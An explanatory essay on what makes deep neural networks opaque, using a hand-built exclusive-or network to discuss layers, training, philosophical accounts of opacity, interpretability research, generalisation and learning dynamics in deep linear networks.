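# Why deep neural networks are called black boxes, and what theory says their layers compute

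## What a deep network is and which questions its layers raise

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, called layers, which run one after another. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and the last list is the output, which might be a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the numbers that govern the layers by adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

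People often call these networks black boxes, although for many of them anyone can download and read every number inside. The networks are opaque in the sense that a person with full access to one still doesn't understand why it does what it does. One response is to ask what a single layer does to its input, and then what follows when many layers run in sequence.

### One layer and many

Write the input as a vector x, which is simply an ordered list of numbers. One layer computes

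ReLU(Wx + b).

Here W is a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, and b is another vector. Multiplying x by W produces several weighted sums of the inputs, one for each row of W. The entries of W are called weights, and the entry in row i and column j determines how strongly input j counts in sum i. The entries of b are called biases, and each one shifts one sum up or down. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t). The layer applies it to each shifted sum separately, so 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 0. ReLU is the layer's non-linearity. Without it, the layer would be an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift.

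A unit is one row of W together with its bias and its ReLU. A layer's width is its number of units. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every number in the incoming list. Some current models drop the biases. For example, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters (weights and other trained numbers) and no biases in its linear layers.

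A network is a composition of layers. With two hidden layers, the layers between input and output, it computes

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The final step usually has no ReLU, so that the output can be negative. Depth here means the number of hidden layers, so this network has depth 2. Many authors also count the output layer. The textbook chapter *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* does so, as does *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* by Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), which gives a network with k hidden layers the depth k + 1.

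### A network small enough to read

Exclusive-or is the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No affine map computes it. For any affine map, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), but for exclusive-or the first sum is 0 and the second is 2.

One hidden layer with two units is enough. Kang, in lecture slides from Seoul National University, gives these weights:

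h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2·h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both units receive the sum of the inputs, which is the number of ones. The first unit passes that count on. The second outputs 0 until the count exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. The network subtracts twice the excess from the count, so its output rises from 0 to 1 as the count goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the count reaches 2. Understanding this also lets us predict the effect of a change. Replacing −2 with −1 raises the output at (1,1) to 1, so the network computes ordinary "or".

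The network's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, so the inputs that give a high output form a stripe along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) points out that a ReLU solution of this shape does not extrapolate beyond the training points. For example, if any number above one half counts as a 1, the input (3, −1) contains exactly one 1, so the answer should be 1, but the network gives 2 − 2·1 = 0.

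The whole network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and one bias at the output. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a long review, gives the same count for an exclusive-or network with the same output weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a large Chinese language model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses about 104 billion to process any one token (a word or a fragment of one). The company released the weights in July 2026, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so they are as open to inspection as the nine above. Reading all of the large model's parameters at one per second would take a person almost 89,000 years.

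Large networks differ from the small one in more than reading time. The small network made sense because a short phrase, "the count" or "the excess over one", describes each unit. The way people train large networks doesn't guarantee that such phrases exist for their units.

### How training sets the weights

A person chose the nine numbers above, but in practice training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The designer first picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, such as the sum of the squared errors. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight and bias. Gradient descent moves all the weights and biases a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The starting weights are random because two units in the same layer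 with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical updates and remain copies of each other.

The "or" network can illustrate a step. With −1 in place of −2, the network is right on three inputs but outputs 1 instead of 0 on (1,1), giving a squared error of 1. Since h₂ = 1 at that input, raising the faulty weight by a small amount δ raises the output by δ and the squared error by about 2δ, so the gradient for this weight is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, which lowers the output at (1,1) to 0.8 and the squared error to 0.64. Repeating the step on this weight alone would bring it ever closer to −2. A real step changes all nine numbers together, and their path is less regular.

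Descent can also stall. Suppose the random starting weights make one of the two hidden units output zero for all four inputs. Slightly changing its incoming weights doesn't change that output, so their gradient is zero and descent never changes them. The other unit cannot compute exclusive-or by itself, so training fails even though good weights exist.

### Representing, approximating and learning

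A network's architecture is the arrangement and widths of its layers, without specific weights. A claim about what a network "can do" may be about which functions the architecture can represent exactly under some choice of weights, which functions it can approximate as closely as desired, or which functions training actually produces. Writers often confuse these questions.

The function x² shows how the first two questions differ. The graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces, so no such network equals x², even between 0 and 1. Ten hidden units in one layer are enough to approximate it there. They can draw the line segments that join the points of the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with an error of at most 0.0025. Beyond 1, the last segment continues in a straight line, so at x = 10 the network outputs 18.1 instead of 100. Universal approximation theorems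 are also restricted to a bounded region, where they guarantee that one sufficiently wide hidden layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) therefore sets approximation aside and examines how many layers a network needs for "equality on the entire domain".

What a network can represent also depends on its architecture. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) studies exclusive-or with inputs of 1 and −1, in a network where training adjusts only the first layer. This network needs at least four hidden units to implement the function, twice as many as the hand-built network has. A function may also be representable only at an impractical width. Brunck and colleagues therefore distinguish the question of whether deeper networks can represent functions that shallower networks of any width cannot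 from the questions of whether depth saves units and whether it helps training.

Exclusive-or also shows that training can fail to learn a function the network is able to represent. In *Neuro-GOMEA*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Everse (2022) compared gradient descent with evolutionary algorithms for training networks with one hidden layer on exclusive-or problems. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate weight settings and recombine the better ones. Everse recorded how often each method reached an acceptable loss with a given number of hidden units. The evolutionary algorithms succeeded with smaller ReLU networks than gradient descent did, so suitable weights existed at those sizes, but gradient descent did not reliably find them. With the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped non-linearity, gradient descent generally succeeded with the smaller networks, so the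 shortfall depended on the non-linearity as well as the training method.

Successful training can produce different networks each time. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examined 296 two-unit ReLU networks that gradient descent had successfully trained on exclusive-or, and identified six qualitatively different solutions. Each hidden unit switches on along a line in the input plane, and 590 of the 592 units had lines at one of four angles, so the variety was limited.

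Two correct networks can differ a good deal in what their units compute. Everse draws a solution in which one hidden unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, and the other only when both inputs are 1. A version with a single output is

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = 1 − h₁ − h₂

This network agrees with the earlier one on the four binary inputs, but its first unit detects "both zero", whereas the earlier network's first unit computed the count. The two networks also give different outputs when x₁ + x₂ is negative. At (−1, −1), the earlier network outputs 0 and this one outputs −2. The training examples therefore don't determine what the hidden units compute or what the network does on other inputs, so knowing the task may not be enough to explain a network.

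### The questions about layers, and the networks they concern

The layers of a deep network raise four questions: what the linear maps do to the input, what the non-linearities do that linear maps cannot, what depth adds beyond one hidden layer, and what training changes in the initial random weights. The first two have short answers for the exclusive-or network. The linear map reduces the two inputs to their sum, and the second ReLU bends the output where the sum is 1. The other two questions barely arise, because the network has a single hidden layer and a person set its weights. This kind of inspection becomes impractical in a network with dozens of layers and thousands of units in each. Theorists therefore study idealised cases in which they can prove results, such as networks of unlimited width or networks whose weights are still random.

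Most of the resulting theorems concern fully connected ReLU networks, while the most widely used models are transformers. A transformer adds a mechanism called attention. At each position in a text, the network uses the text to compute how much weight to give other positions, then mixes in their vectors using those weights. It also adds each step's output to that step's input, where a plain network would replace the input, and rescales the vectors between operations.

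Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a transformer as a whole is not made of linear pieces as a ReLU network is. The non-linearity often differs too; Moonshot AI lists one called SiTU-GLU for Kimi K3. The word "layer" also changes meaning, since each of Kimi K3's 93 layers is a block that contains an attention step and further steps. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of recent language models, describes GLM-5.4 as running 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token passes through 106 layer applications.

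Transformers still contain fully connected layers, which act on the vector at each position separately. A theorem about ReLU networks can apply fairly directly to these layers if their non-linearity is close enough to ReLU. Extending the theorem to the whole model takes a further argument, which nobody has yet supplied for most of these theorems.

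## What is opaque about a network whose weights are all known

Anyone can download the weights of the language model Kimi K3, yet people understand it much less well than the nine-parameter exclusive-or network, so secrecy does not explain the difference. Jenna Burrell (2016) separated three sources of opacity in machine learning: owners conceal how a system works, readers lack the training to follow it, or optimisation in very many dimensions produces something that does not match the way people reason. The third remains even for an expert who has all the weights. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside the first two and considers only the opacity that remains for skilled builders and users.

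### What the expert would need to know

Philosophers first worked out the idea of opacity for computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. In a mathematical proof, for example, the relevant elements are the steps that matter for justifying the theorem. The process is essentially opaque if the limits of human minds prevent the person from ever knowing them all.

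By this definition, the exclusive-or network is opaque to someone who has only glanced at its formulas, and stops being opaque once they work through the four inputs. Whether Kimi K3 is opaque depends on what counts as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to all of us, but so is a large company's monthly payroll run, which nobody finds mysterious. If the relevant elements are a shorter description of what the multiplications achieve, the model is opaque today, and whether it must remain so is an open question.

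*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into three properties that a model can have separately. One is simulatability, which a model has if a person can carry out every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The exclusive-or network needs six multiplications. Kimi K3 needs about one multiplication for each parameter it uses on a token, so a person doing one per second would take roughly 3,300 years to produce one token.

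Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The hand-built exclusive-or network meets this definition, but a large trained model may not. Such explanations can be fragile even in a linear model. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

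Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Nobody can prove this for deep networks. Even the exclusive-or architecture lacks this guarantee, because gradient descent sometimes stalls on it and successful runs end in different networks. A person can therefore understand a finished network completely without being able to predict what training would produce.

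Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one execution on particular hardware and data. Run transparency matters because hardware can fail. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and someone studying only the algorithm or the code would not find the damage. For the exclusive-or network, the algorithm is "count the ones and subtract twice the excess over one", the code is three formulas, and a run is one input on one machine.

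An engineer can record every intermediate number in a run of a large network and knows how each unit computes its output. But Creel finds that we lack functional transparency. We can trace thousands of units as they respond to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

Creel also objects that simulating a model on one input, as Lipton's definition seems to allow, reveals only one path through it. A person can check all four inputs of the exclusive-or network. But there are about 10³⁰ possible images of 100 black-or-white pixels, so understanding a network that classifies such images requires a general description of how it treats them.

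### The argument from the weights

The argument that a trained network is opaque rests on four claims: a full list of weights is not an explanation, individual units often have no single meaning, many different lists of weights compute the same function, and an optimiser rather than a designer chose the weights. All four are largely true, but they don't prove that nobody could ever explain the network.

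Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg to illustrate the gap between a list and an explanation. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would give us a huge amount of data, but we would not know how to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Similarly, a person had to find the description "twice the excess over one", because it is not among the nine numbers of the exclusive-or network.

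But physicists did find the concept of temperature, and people who study networks have better access to their subject than most scientists. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value, and can easily repeat any experiment. They conclude that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Complexity is one of the things that make a process opaque in Humphreys' sense, so the disagreement is partly about words. Still, a list of weights is unusually good evidence from which to build an explanation.

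Other kinds of models have this gap too. Lipton notes that a long list of rules, or a deep decision tree (a nested series of if-else questions), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard adds five common properties of deep networks, one at a time, to small models that people already understand. Søgaard calls a model inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. Only size was enough to make a model inference-opaque. Non-linearity was not enough, because a ReLU resembles a simple tax that starts at a threshold, and a person can follow two ReLUs in sequence.

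Søgaard's evidence that size makes a model opaque includes the Naive Bayes classifier, which might sort film reviews by adding up the evidence from each word. Søgaard argues that with a million parameters, it becomes opaque too, since a decision may depend on more words than anyone can keep in mind. But each number in the classifier has a stated meaning, roughly how common a word is in good or bad reviews, so a reader can look up the effect of deleting one word. The effect of a weight deep inside a network depends on what many other units are doing, so even a small question like this is hard to answer.

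#### Units without a single meaning

A worked case shows how a unit can be useful without standing for any one thing. Suppose a layer has to pass on whether a picture contains a wheel, a face or a leaf, but has only two units, h₁ and h₂. Their outputs can be (1, 0) for a wheel, (1, 1) for a face and (0, 1) for a leaf. Three units in the next layer can then recover all three features:

wheel = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
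face = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)
leaf = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

The first unit responds to both wheels and faces, so anyone who labels it a wheel detector or a face detector will be wrong about some pictures. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units and each feature is a pattern across several units. A picture with both a wheel and a leaf produces (1, 1), which the next layer processes as a face. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Søgaard cites Elhage and colleagues (2022) for the view that networks encode concepts this way.

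One reply is that a unit can have a compound meaning and still be intelligible. Søgaard compares hidden units to momentum, the product of mass and velocity, which scientists use without difficulty. The comparison works for combinations of a few simple quantities but less well for a unit that mixes hundreds. Another reply, based on superposition, is to look for patterns across units instead. Researchers do this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's outputs as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

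Recent evidence also complicates the claim that single units are the wrong parts of a network to study. Many researchers have built circuits, which are sets of parts that together produce some behaviour, from learned features because they believed the units to be uninterpretable. *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits of single units are about as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, meaning that they need a similarly small share of the available parts. This removes one reason for preferring features, but it does not show that people can describe the units in those circuits, because even a small circuit can consist of units that are hard to describe.

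#### Different weights, same function

If we swap two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. A layer of n units has n! such orderings. That is more than 3.6 million for ten units, and for a thousand units it is a number with 2,568 digits. (Søgaard gives the same formula but applies it to parameters, which one cannot reorder so freely.)

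Rescaling adds infinitely many more versions. For any positive number c, ReLU(ct) equals c·ReLU(t), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. In the exclusive-or network, the second unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and has an output weight of −2. Replacing it with ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) and an output weight of −1 gives the same output for every input. So the size of a single weight means little unless we know the scale of the weights on the other side of the unit.

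These symmetries are less of an obstacle than the large numbers make them seem. Reordering a network's units, like renaming the variables in a computer program, does not change how it works, so an explanation such as "one unit computes the count" remains true in any order. A convention can also remove most of the ambiguity, for example by scaling each unit's incoming weights to a fixed length and then sorting the units.

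Networks that differ by more than a symmetry may need separate explanations, as the qualitatively different solutions to exclusive-or do. It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, learn similar representations of their inputs, but add that the apparent similarity depends heavily on the measure used.

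#### Weights that nobody designed

According to the book chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, machine learning models, unlike other statistical models, contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, and they have too many weights for anyone to monitor how training adjusts them. Søgaard calls a network training-opaque if experts cannot say how its parameters came from its training data, and attributes this opacity to training on small batches in a random order. Even a network with two parameters would be opaque in this sense, because each parameter might reflect millions of examples and their order.

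A network's training history, however, is separate from how it works. Søgaard imagines drawing weights at random and happening to get exactly those of a trained network. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to explain, even though only one was trained.

Human design doesn't guarantee understanding either. Programmers write climate models by hand, but Creel describes how the models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory, until it is no longer clear what algorithm the whole program carries out. Nobody designed the algorithm that a trained network carries out, so nobody can explain it from memory, but somebody may still be able to discover an explanation.

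### When a user can do without an explanation

Scientists can learn from a model they don't understand. If a network suggests that a compound will kill a bacterium, a laboratory can test the compound, and the result is equally good evidence whatever happened inside the network. For such uses, the important question is how well the model's outputs match the world. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* distinguishes external opacity, a problem of validating the model against the phenomenon, from internal opacity, which concerns the model's workings. Sullivan argues that both problems become more demanding when mistakes would be more serious.

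The argument is weaker where nobody can check the outputs independently. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep networks for sorting particle collisions. The detectors register 600 million events each second, and the sorting procedure keeps about 100 of them and discards the rest. A network might systematically discard an interesting kind of event, a prospect some physicists called "a nightmare", and no later analysis of the saved data would show the loss.

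Lipton recounts a similar medical case. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk. Someone could find this danger by examining what the model had learned, but not by measuring its accuracy on past records.

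### How far people have got in reverse-engineering trained models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the algorithms inside trained networks. Much of the current work follows *Circuit Tracing*, a paper in which Anthropic researchers trained a substitute for the fully connected layers of an 18-layer language model. The substitute is built from parts that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how these parts influence one another and the output.

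The graphs describe a "replacement model" that only approximates the original, so researchers need to check that the original behaves the same way for each finding. The graphs also don't always make sense to the people who draw them. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. This estimate is rough and depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying.

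A graph for one prompt may not explain the behaviour in general, which is Creel's objection to tracing single paths. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives examples from a task in which a model should add "Mary" to a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the two names. In Pythia, a family of open research models, it varied with small changes of wording. When the researchers translated the task, the circuits in different languages shared components, but the signals between them were specific to each language.

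The work is also slow, because someone has to describe what each part of a graph responds to. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for this labelling, and ADAG also generates its descriptions automatically. Automation makes larger studies practical, but a label that sounds right may be wrong. Lipton warned in 2016 that people who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience may get plausible ones that mislead.

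Researchers cannot find out how a model reached an answer just by asking it. Anthropic's summary of its July 2026 work on Claude, carried by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes a small set of internal representations that the model can report on, "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing". If that is right, even an accurate self-report would omit most of the computation.

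Any summary of a network short enough to understand must leave things out. Søgaard describes this as a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness to the original. Some methods can delete 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but that would still leave 50,000 in a network of a million parameters and 140 billion in Kimi K3.

Simon and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability still largely qualitative, and note that its practitioners do not yet agree on a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without an agreed unit to count, it is difficult to say how much of any model people have explained.

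### Why training produces networks that work

Even if researchers explained every part of Kimi K3, they would not know why gradient descent found this network, or why what it learned from its training examples carries over to new text. People who call deep learning a black box sometimes mean that it lacks a theory that answers such questions, rather than that a particular network is hard to understand. Progress on one problem does not necessarily bring progress on the other.

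*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* provides the best-known evidence that knowing a network's weights leaves something unexplained. It compares networks trained on true labels with ones trained on random labels.

The experiment, published in 2016, used CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". The researchers replaced every training label with a random class, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "ship". They kept the step size and the other training settings the same as for the true labels.

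The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On new images they did no better than guessing, which with ten classes means an error of 90%. In further experiments, each label had probability p of being replaced by a random class. At p = 0.5, about 45% of the labels were wrong, because one random draw in ten picks the right class. The error on new images approached 90% as p approached 1. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to converge on them sooner than on real photographs with random labels.

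Classical theory explains success on new data by bounding the generalisation gap, which is the error on new examples minus the error on the training examples. It guarantees a small gap if the model can fit only a limited variety of labellings, because a good fit is then unlikely to be a coincidence. A network that can fit random labels has no such limit, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

A useful explanation must take account of the data, because the architecture and the training settings were the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap was 90 percentage points. Any guarantee that ignores the labels must cover that case too, so it can't give a bound below 90 points for the network that learned from true labels.

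*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, considers the reply that training in practice reaches only a simple subset of the functions a network could represent. If that subset were simple in the classical sense, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels, but they succeeded. Regularisation, which uses penalties and other restraints to discourage complicated solutions, does not explain why the networks generalise either. The original experiments found that it can help, but that networks may generalise well without it and that it does not ensure good generalisation by itself.

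Networks trained on random labels can do more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) first trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images and then trained them further on fresh images. The first stage sometimes made the second easier, so the networks had learned something about the images. Under other conditions it made the second stage harder, which the paper attributes to later layers having become too specialised. The random labels therefore affected layers of the same network differently.

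Researchers disagree about whether a theory of deep learning is possible. Simon and colleagues argue that one is already emerging, a "learning mechanics" that predicts averages and other coarse quantities, much as physics does for large numbers of particles. Their practical examples include a rule for how the step size should change with a network's width, which lets engineers find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one. The rule comes from an analysis of infinitely wide networks, and they acknowledge that this analysis does not fully explain why the rule works at the widths people use.

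Sceptics reply that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the most informative systems are recent, that the field has grown, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. Sceptics also complain that theorists study objects far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues concede that a full account of language models will take a long time, and in the near term they hope for theories of separate pieces. They list open problems that they expect theorists to be able to solve within the next decade. One is whether training favours simple functions in any precise sense, which is close to the question that the random-label experiment raised ten years earlier.

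Even a successful theory of this kind would not explain individual answers. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. As an example, they suggest trying to write a formula that tells dogs from cats by pixel brightness. Nobody knows how to do this, which is why people train networks for the task.

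## What linear maps and non-linearities each contribute

A layer uses an affine map to combine its inputs, then applies a non-linearity to each result. Removing the non-linearity shows what the affine maps can do alone.

### Linear layers collapse into one

Without ReLUs or biases, a network with two hidden layers computes W₃(W₂(W₁x)). Matrix multiplication allows us to regroup this as (W₃W₂W₁)x, and the product W₃W₂W₁ is a single matrix that can replace the whole network. Biases make no difference, because two affine layers give

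W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one matrix plus a constant.

If we remove the ReLUs from the hand-built exclusive-or network, its hidden units output x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the network computes

(x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂.

This is right on three of the four binary inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 at (0,0). Changing the weights or adding more linear layers would not help, because the result would still be an affine map, and no affine map computes exclusive-or.

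On a real computer, a nominally linear network can compute a non-linear function because rounding is itself a non-linearity. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) demonstrates this using the way some software rounds numbers smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ to zero. Let m be the smallest positive number that isn't rounded to zero. Adding 0.4m and 0.5m and then dividing by m gives 0, but dividing each by m first and then adding gives 0.9. The researchers kept the values in a nominally linear network with two hidden layers near this threshold and trained it by trying random changes to the weights. It classified 96.7% of new handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92% when trained by ordinary gradient descent, which cannot take the rounding into account.

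### What one matrix can do

The singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ, splits the action of any matrix W into three steps. First, Vᵀ rotates the input, possibly with a reflection. Then S multiplies each coordinate by a number that is zero or positive, called a singular value, and adds or removes coordinates if the output has a different number of them. Finally, U rotates the result, again possibly with a reflection. The matrix therefore sends a set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each one by its singular value. It drops any direction whose singular value is zero.

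In the exclusive-or network, both rows of W₁ are (1, 1). This matrix doubles the length of any vector along (1, 1) and sends any vector along (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ only along (1, −1), so the layer gives both the same output, and no later layer can separate them. Losing this distinction is useful here because exclusive-or equals 1 for both inputs.

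The width of each layer in a linear network limits how many independent input directions can affect the output. If the network has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of ten units, the product of its weight matrices has at most ten non-zero singular values, however wide the other layers are.

### Depth changes how linear networks learn

The collapse limits which functions a linear network can represent, but training the network still differs from training a single matrix, because gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately rather than their product. In *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) worked out the consequences for deep linear networks, which in this literature include networks with a single hidden layer.

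The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so the network computes w₂w₁x. Suppose the right answer is sx, the average of x² is 1, and the loss is half the average squared error. Write a for the product w₂w₁. With very small steps, gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − a) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, the product changes at the rate

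2a(s − a).

A network with no hidden layer has a single weight b, which changes at the rate s − b, so it learns fastest at the start. With a hidden layer, the rate has an extra factor a. While both weights are tiny, each slows the other's growth, so the network barely improves. It speeds up as the weights grow and slows again as a approaches s.

Solving the first equation gives an S-shaped curve,

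a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where a₀ is the starting value of the product. The single weight follows b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t)) + b₀e^(−t).

For a larger network, the singular value decomposition splits the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs into modes. Each mode has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value s, which measures how strongly the data link the two directions. Under the theory's assumptions, each mode follows its own curve independently of the others. The table shows how much of a strong mode (s = 3) and a weak mode (s = 1) each kind of network has learned when both start from 0.001.

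| Time | One hidden layer, strong mode | One hidden layer, weak mode | No hidden layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At time 2, the network with a hidden layer has learned the strong mode and almost nothing of the weak one. The other network learns both modes together. In general, the time a deep linear network needs to learn a mode is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the size of the starting weights.

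*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies these curves to a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The first mode is the same for all four items, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The broader distinctions have larger singular values, so the network learns them first.

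As a result, some of the network's predictions get worse before they get better. Consider the property "can fly", coded as 1 for the canary and 0 for the others. With only the first mode, the network predicts the overall average, 0.25, for every item. The second mode changes this to 0.5 for both animals and 0 for both plants. The third mode raises the canary to 1 and returns the salmon to 0. The salmon's score rises before it falls, although no training example showed a salmon that could fly. Saxe and colleagues prove that this rise and fall never happens in a linear network without a hidden layer.

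#### How far the linear results carry

The exact curves assume squared error, very small steps, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and small starting weights that already line up with the modes. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) allows correlated inputs as long as their correlations have the same principal directions as the modes.

The assumption of alignment is also less restrictive than it looks. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that with small starting weights, the directions settle first and the network then learns the strengths in stages, with pauses between them. During each pause, the network computes the modes it has learned so far and leaves out the rest. Smaller starting weights lengthen the pauses, but each jump still takes about the same time. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), a deep linear network can already classify inputs exactly as the final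 solution would while its loss has hardly moved, because a classification depends on which score is largest, even if all the scores are still tiny.

The order of learning depends more on the training setup. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a deeper linear network still learned five modes from strongest to weakest when each step used only a random sample of the data, though every mode took longer. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes spectral gradient descent, a variant that learns all modes at the same rate, so the weak ones, which have smaller final values to reach, finish first. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, contrasts the staged pattern with "lazy" training, in which a wide network starts near a good solution and learns much as a model without hidden layers would. Learning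 the strongest modes first therefore depends on combining depth with small starting weights and ordinary gradient descent.

Simon and colleagues compare such solvable cases to the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition about more complicated systems. Some evidence supports the comparison. Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with an earlier simulation of a non-linear network, which also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) extends exact linear solutions to some non-linear networks and finds that the main qualitative predictions hold in experiments, but lists the difficulty of extending the theory to deep non-linear networks as a key limitation.

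### Which non-linearities are enough

Universal approximation theorems differ in which non-linearities they allow. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one for a single hidden layer whose non-linearity σ is continuous and tends to 1 as its input goes to infinity and to 0 as it goes to minus infinity. Let f be any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive tolerance. Then for some number N of units there are weights for which

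G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than ε at every such input. Here w₁·x is the weighted sum that the first unit computes. The theorem places no limit on N or on the size of the weights.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed σ to have jumps, provided that it never decreases and rises from 0 to 1. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because it grows without limit, but the difference ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) does, since it is 0 for negative t, climbs to 1 at t = 1 and stays there. The result therefore also covers ReLU networks, with two ReLU units replacing each original unit.

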